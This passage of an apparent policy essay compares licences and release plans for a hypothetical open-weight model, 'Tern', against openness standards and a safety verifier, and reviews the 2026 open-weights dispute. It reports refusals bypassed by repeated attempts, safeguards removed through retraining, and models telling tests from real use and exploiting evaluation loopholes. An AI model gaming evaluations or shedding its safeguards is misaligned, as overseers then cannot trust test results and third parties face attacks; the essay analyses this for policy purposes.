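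| EU licence test | Qualifies | Open to dispute: some bans are broad | Fails: user limit | Fails: weights private |
| Digital Public Goods Standard | Fails: data not public | Fails: use restrictions, data not public | Fails: use restrictions, data not public | Fails: no open licence |
| Fairly Trained | Fails: no permission for the web text | Fails: same reason | Fails: same reason | Fails: same reason |
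| Safety verifier | Refuses: safeguards come off | Refuses: same reason | Refuses: same reason | Approves, while monitoring works |

Apache 2.0 receives the most approvals, but the verifier rejects it. The interface plan fails every test of openness but is the only one the verifier accepts. OpenRAIL-M, which its drafters wrote to make releases more responsible, is certain to qualify only for the OpenRAIL-M label.

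The verifier gives the same answer for all three sets of weights because the licence doesn't affect how easily Tern's refusals can be removed. Fairly Trained gives the same answer in all four columns. If the company had bought licences for all its training text, Tern would pass Fairly Trained's test under every plan, and no other result would change.

### Reading a text and testing a model

An OSI reviewer can fill in the first row without running Tern. For the OSAID and the Digital Public Goods Standard, a reviewer must also check which files the company has published, but this is still mostly reading. The EU test also starts with reading, but if a licence contains safety terms, an official has to judge whether they are proportionate.

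A safety verifier has to try to misuse Tern, not just ask it ordinary questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task during testing. The testers got past the refusals by repeating the attempt a few times. Tests can also miss things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

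Even a good test of the model covers only part of the risk. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* summarises a framework by researchers who argue that safety depends as much on the surrounding system, including its safeguards and moderation, as on the model. A verifier can inspect these under plan (d) because the company runs them. Under the other plans, everyone who downloads Tern builds their own system.

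The tests also bind different people. Freedom criteria limit the licensor, who cannot use an approved licence to forbid a bank or a police force from running Tern, and they work without anyone else's cooperation. Use restrictions need the cooperation of every recipient, including those who received the model from someone else and never saw the terms.

Many recipients will not see a model's use restrictions. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face and traced 133,812 models derived from 1,916 originals that carried use restrictions. The share still showing any restriction halved about every 1.3 steps of derivation. Public records were enough to determine the restrictions' status for only 38% of models after one step and 9% after seven. The restrictions may still apply in law,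 but a developer working from a third-generation copy of Tern would often have no way of knowing.

How long a result stays valid depends on the test. An OSI approval has no end date, because the licence text does not change. The Digital Public Goods Alliance and Fairly Trained reassess every year. A safety verdict could go out of date within weeks if someone connects Tern to better hacking tools or finds a cheaper way to remove its refusals. Expiry has consequences only under plan (d), where the company can still fix or close the service.

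The tests also differ in who a wrong approval harms. If the OSI approved a badly drafted licence, a business might build on a model and find that it lacked a permission it had counted on. If the company wrongly decided that plan (b) met the EU test, the company itself would risk the fine. A safety verifier's mistake would harm third parties that chose neither Tern nor the verifier, such as a hospital whose network the altered copy attacks.

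Nobody has settled who would owe the hospital compensation. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says there is no precedent on whether releasing an open-weight model that later enables a large attack is negligent. *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, argues that several parties can be responsible for the same incident, each for the part it controlled. The developer controls training and testing, the hosting site controls its checks on uploaded files, and the product maker controls what data and tools the model can reach. On that reasoning, a verifier would answer for the quality of its tests.

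### How much danger published weights add

The verifier in the table assesses what Tern can do. Many researchers prefer to assess marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models and tools.

Open models have been catching up with closed ones at hacking. AISI reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI thinks the comparison slightly underestimates what the open models can do.

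AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had announced as an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts.

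OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on biology before releasing its weights in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that other open models did about as well. People could therefore already download models with most of the same capability, although OpenAI's researchers accepted that the release could add some.

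If people can download Kimi K3, a copy of Tern with its refusals removed gives attackers little they didn't already have. A verifier that measured marginal risk might therefore approve all four plans, whereas the verifier in the table refuses three. The weakness of this approach is that every developer can justify its release by pointing to the previous one. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has something to lose by conceding this.

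The evidence on safeguards is less favourable to open weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make them harder to remove. People have already published thousands of text models retrained to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many open image generators carry a RAIL that forbids exploiting minors, but the ban has evidently not stopped this use.

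Developers have tried to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover by training a finished model to forget it, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best versions of this method resist only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Casper and colleagues describe a filter for biological material that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and left the model much harder to misuse. A different filter did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering would probably do little for Tern, because a model that can find security flaws to fix them can also find them to attack.

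Keeping weights private does not remove the danger either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid retraining service. The verifier's approval of plan (d) should therefore depend on whether the company lets customers retrain Tern and, if so, on what checks it makes.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

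These findings became part of a political argument after Kimi K3's release in July 2026. American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and noted that closed developers would benefit from tighter scrutiny of such models.

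Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared two days later. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it had 235 signatories by 2 August, including NVIDIA, Amazon, the Linux Foundation and, as a late addition, OpenAI.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

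Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign. In a post setting out Anthropic's position, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposed banning US companies from using Chinese open models, arguing that legitimate American businesses were unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wanted mandatory safety tests instead, with an exemption for less capable models.

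Amodei disagreed with the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. He argued that an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

Each side may be right about a different danger. A software company can send out a fix for a security flaw soon after finding it, so giving defenders good models plausibly helps. Mishcon de Reya supports this with the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own closed models carried out while running with reduced refusals. The defenders had only commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. But that incident offers little evidence about biology, where a defender with an excellent model still has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

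The main disagreement is over whether to wait for demonstrated harm, as the signatories would. Waiting is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but copies of published weights cannot be recalled after harm is found. Testing before release suits published weights better, provided that the threshold exempts small developers in practice. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

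Each side's arguments match its commercial interests. Anthropic competes with open models, and NVIDIA sells chips used to run them. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes a White House official on 24 November describing "strong support" for open-weight models.

Neither side has proposed approving licences, and both seem to expect little from release terms, though they have the most at stake. The letter does not mention use restrictions, and Amodei's measures concern chips, the copying of closed models through their outputs, and testing.

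### The arguments over approving safety terms

The best argument for approving safety terms is that it would help buyers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies that use open-weight models, calls the licence the first legal issue to settle, because developers increasingly write their own licences. If a body had approved a few standard sets of safety terms, a city buying a chatbot for housing advice could require one of them in its tender. The terms would then be part of the supplier's contract with the city, so they would bind the supplier whether or not copyright covers the weights.

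Demand from buyers like the city would also give developers a reason to keep use restrictions that they now drop in favour of Apache 2.0.

The argument from liability is weaker, because a victim's claim usually would not depend on the licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists EU product liability law as a way to pursue businesses that deploy modified models, and Mishcon de Reya observes that regulators generally look at foreseeable risk and capability, not at how a developer licenses a model. A court might still find it useful that a supplier had broken a published and approved term, since the supplier could then hardly claim that nobody foresaw the harm.

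The most serious objection to approving safety terms is that it could give false assurance. A body that did so would approve plan (b) and refuse plan (a), although the weights are identical and the verifier refused both. Worse, Tern under an OpenRAIL would carry a seal that a harmless translation model under Apache 2.0 could not get. A careful name for the seal, such as "approved use terms", would reduce the confusion, but many buyers would still take it as a statement about the model.

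The list of harms would also be hard to settle. Almost everyone would ban help with attacks on hospitals, but an approved ban on hacking would need an exception for security firms, which attack their clients' systems with permission. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial models regularly refuse this work, so the firms run open weights on their own computers. Somebody would have to decide what counts as permission. Military use would be even harder to settle, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

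The third objection is gatekeeping. Large companies could send lawyers to every drafting meeting, and hosting sites might favour models with the seal. Eurasia Review's *We Shouldn’t Have One Definition To AI Open Source Models* argues that competing definitions of open-source AI are useful for now because the industry is still learning which safety measures work, and the same could apply to safety terms. But gatekeeping is a bigger worry with compulsory testing, which costs far more than adopting a standard text. A voluntary scheme with no fee would exclude few developers.

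Approval would therefore do the most good where a known buyer signs a contract, and the least for weights that anyone can download.

### What a workable scheme would have to specify

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common framework for deciding when developers should release advanced models with open weights, so the industry has no existing standard to borrow. A scheme that covered both release terms and models would have to answer at least these questions in writing.

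- **Which object, in which form?** An approval should name the version of the text, the version of the model and the method of release.
- **How capable must a model be before tests apply?** Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. They also want lower danger thresholds for open weights than for closed models.
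- **Compared with what?** The scheme has to choose between an absolute limit and marginal risk. If it chooses marginal risk, it also needs a fixed baseline or a regular review, so that small increases cannot accumulate unnoticed.
- **Against which attacker?** A beginner cannot retrain a large model, but a skilled team can do it once and post the result for beginners to download. The tests should therefore assume at least the skilled team.
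- **Which harms, with which exceptions?** Somebody outside the developer and the verifier has to decide, and there has to be a way to appeal.
- **How do the terms travel?** Xu and colleagues simulated rules for hosting sites. Rules that only copied a parent model's licence to its descendants needed near-complete enforcement. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, including for models with no traceable parent, worked at moderate enforcement.
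- **When does the approval end?** Tse and colleagues would require new tests after a material change in the training data, the tools a model can use or the form of release.

The scheme would also need rules on who compensates victims of a mistaken approval. For instance, it could require verifiers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine the verifiers' methods.

A verifier can approve a release in stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026, first to vetted security partners, then through an interface, and finally as weights. Tern's company could do the same, starting with plan (d) and asking the verifier for a separate decision before publishing anything. It can move from (d) to (a) whenever the evidence supports it, but it cannot move back.
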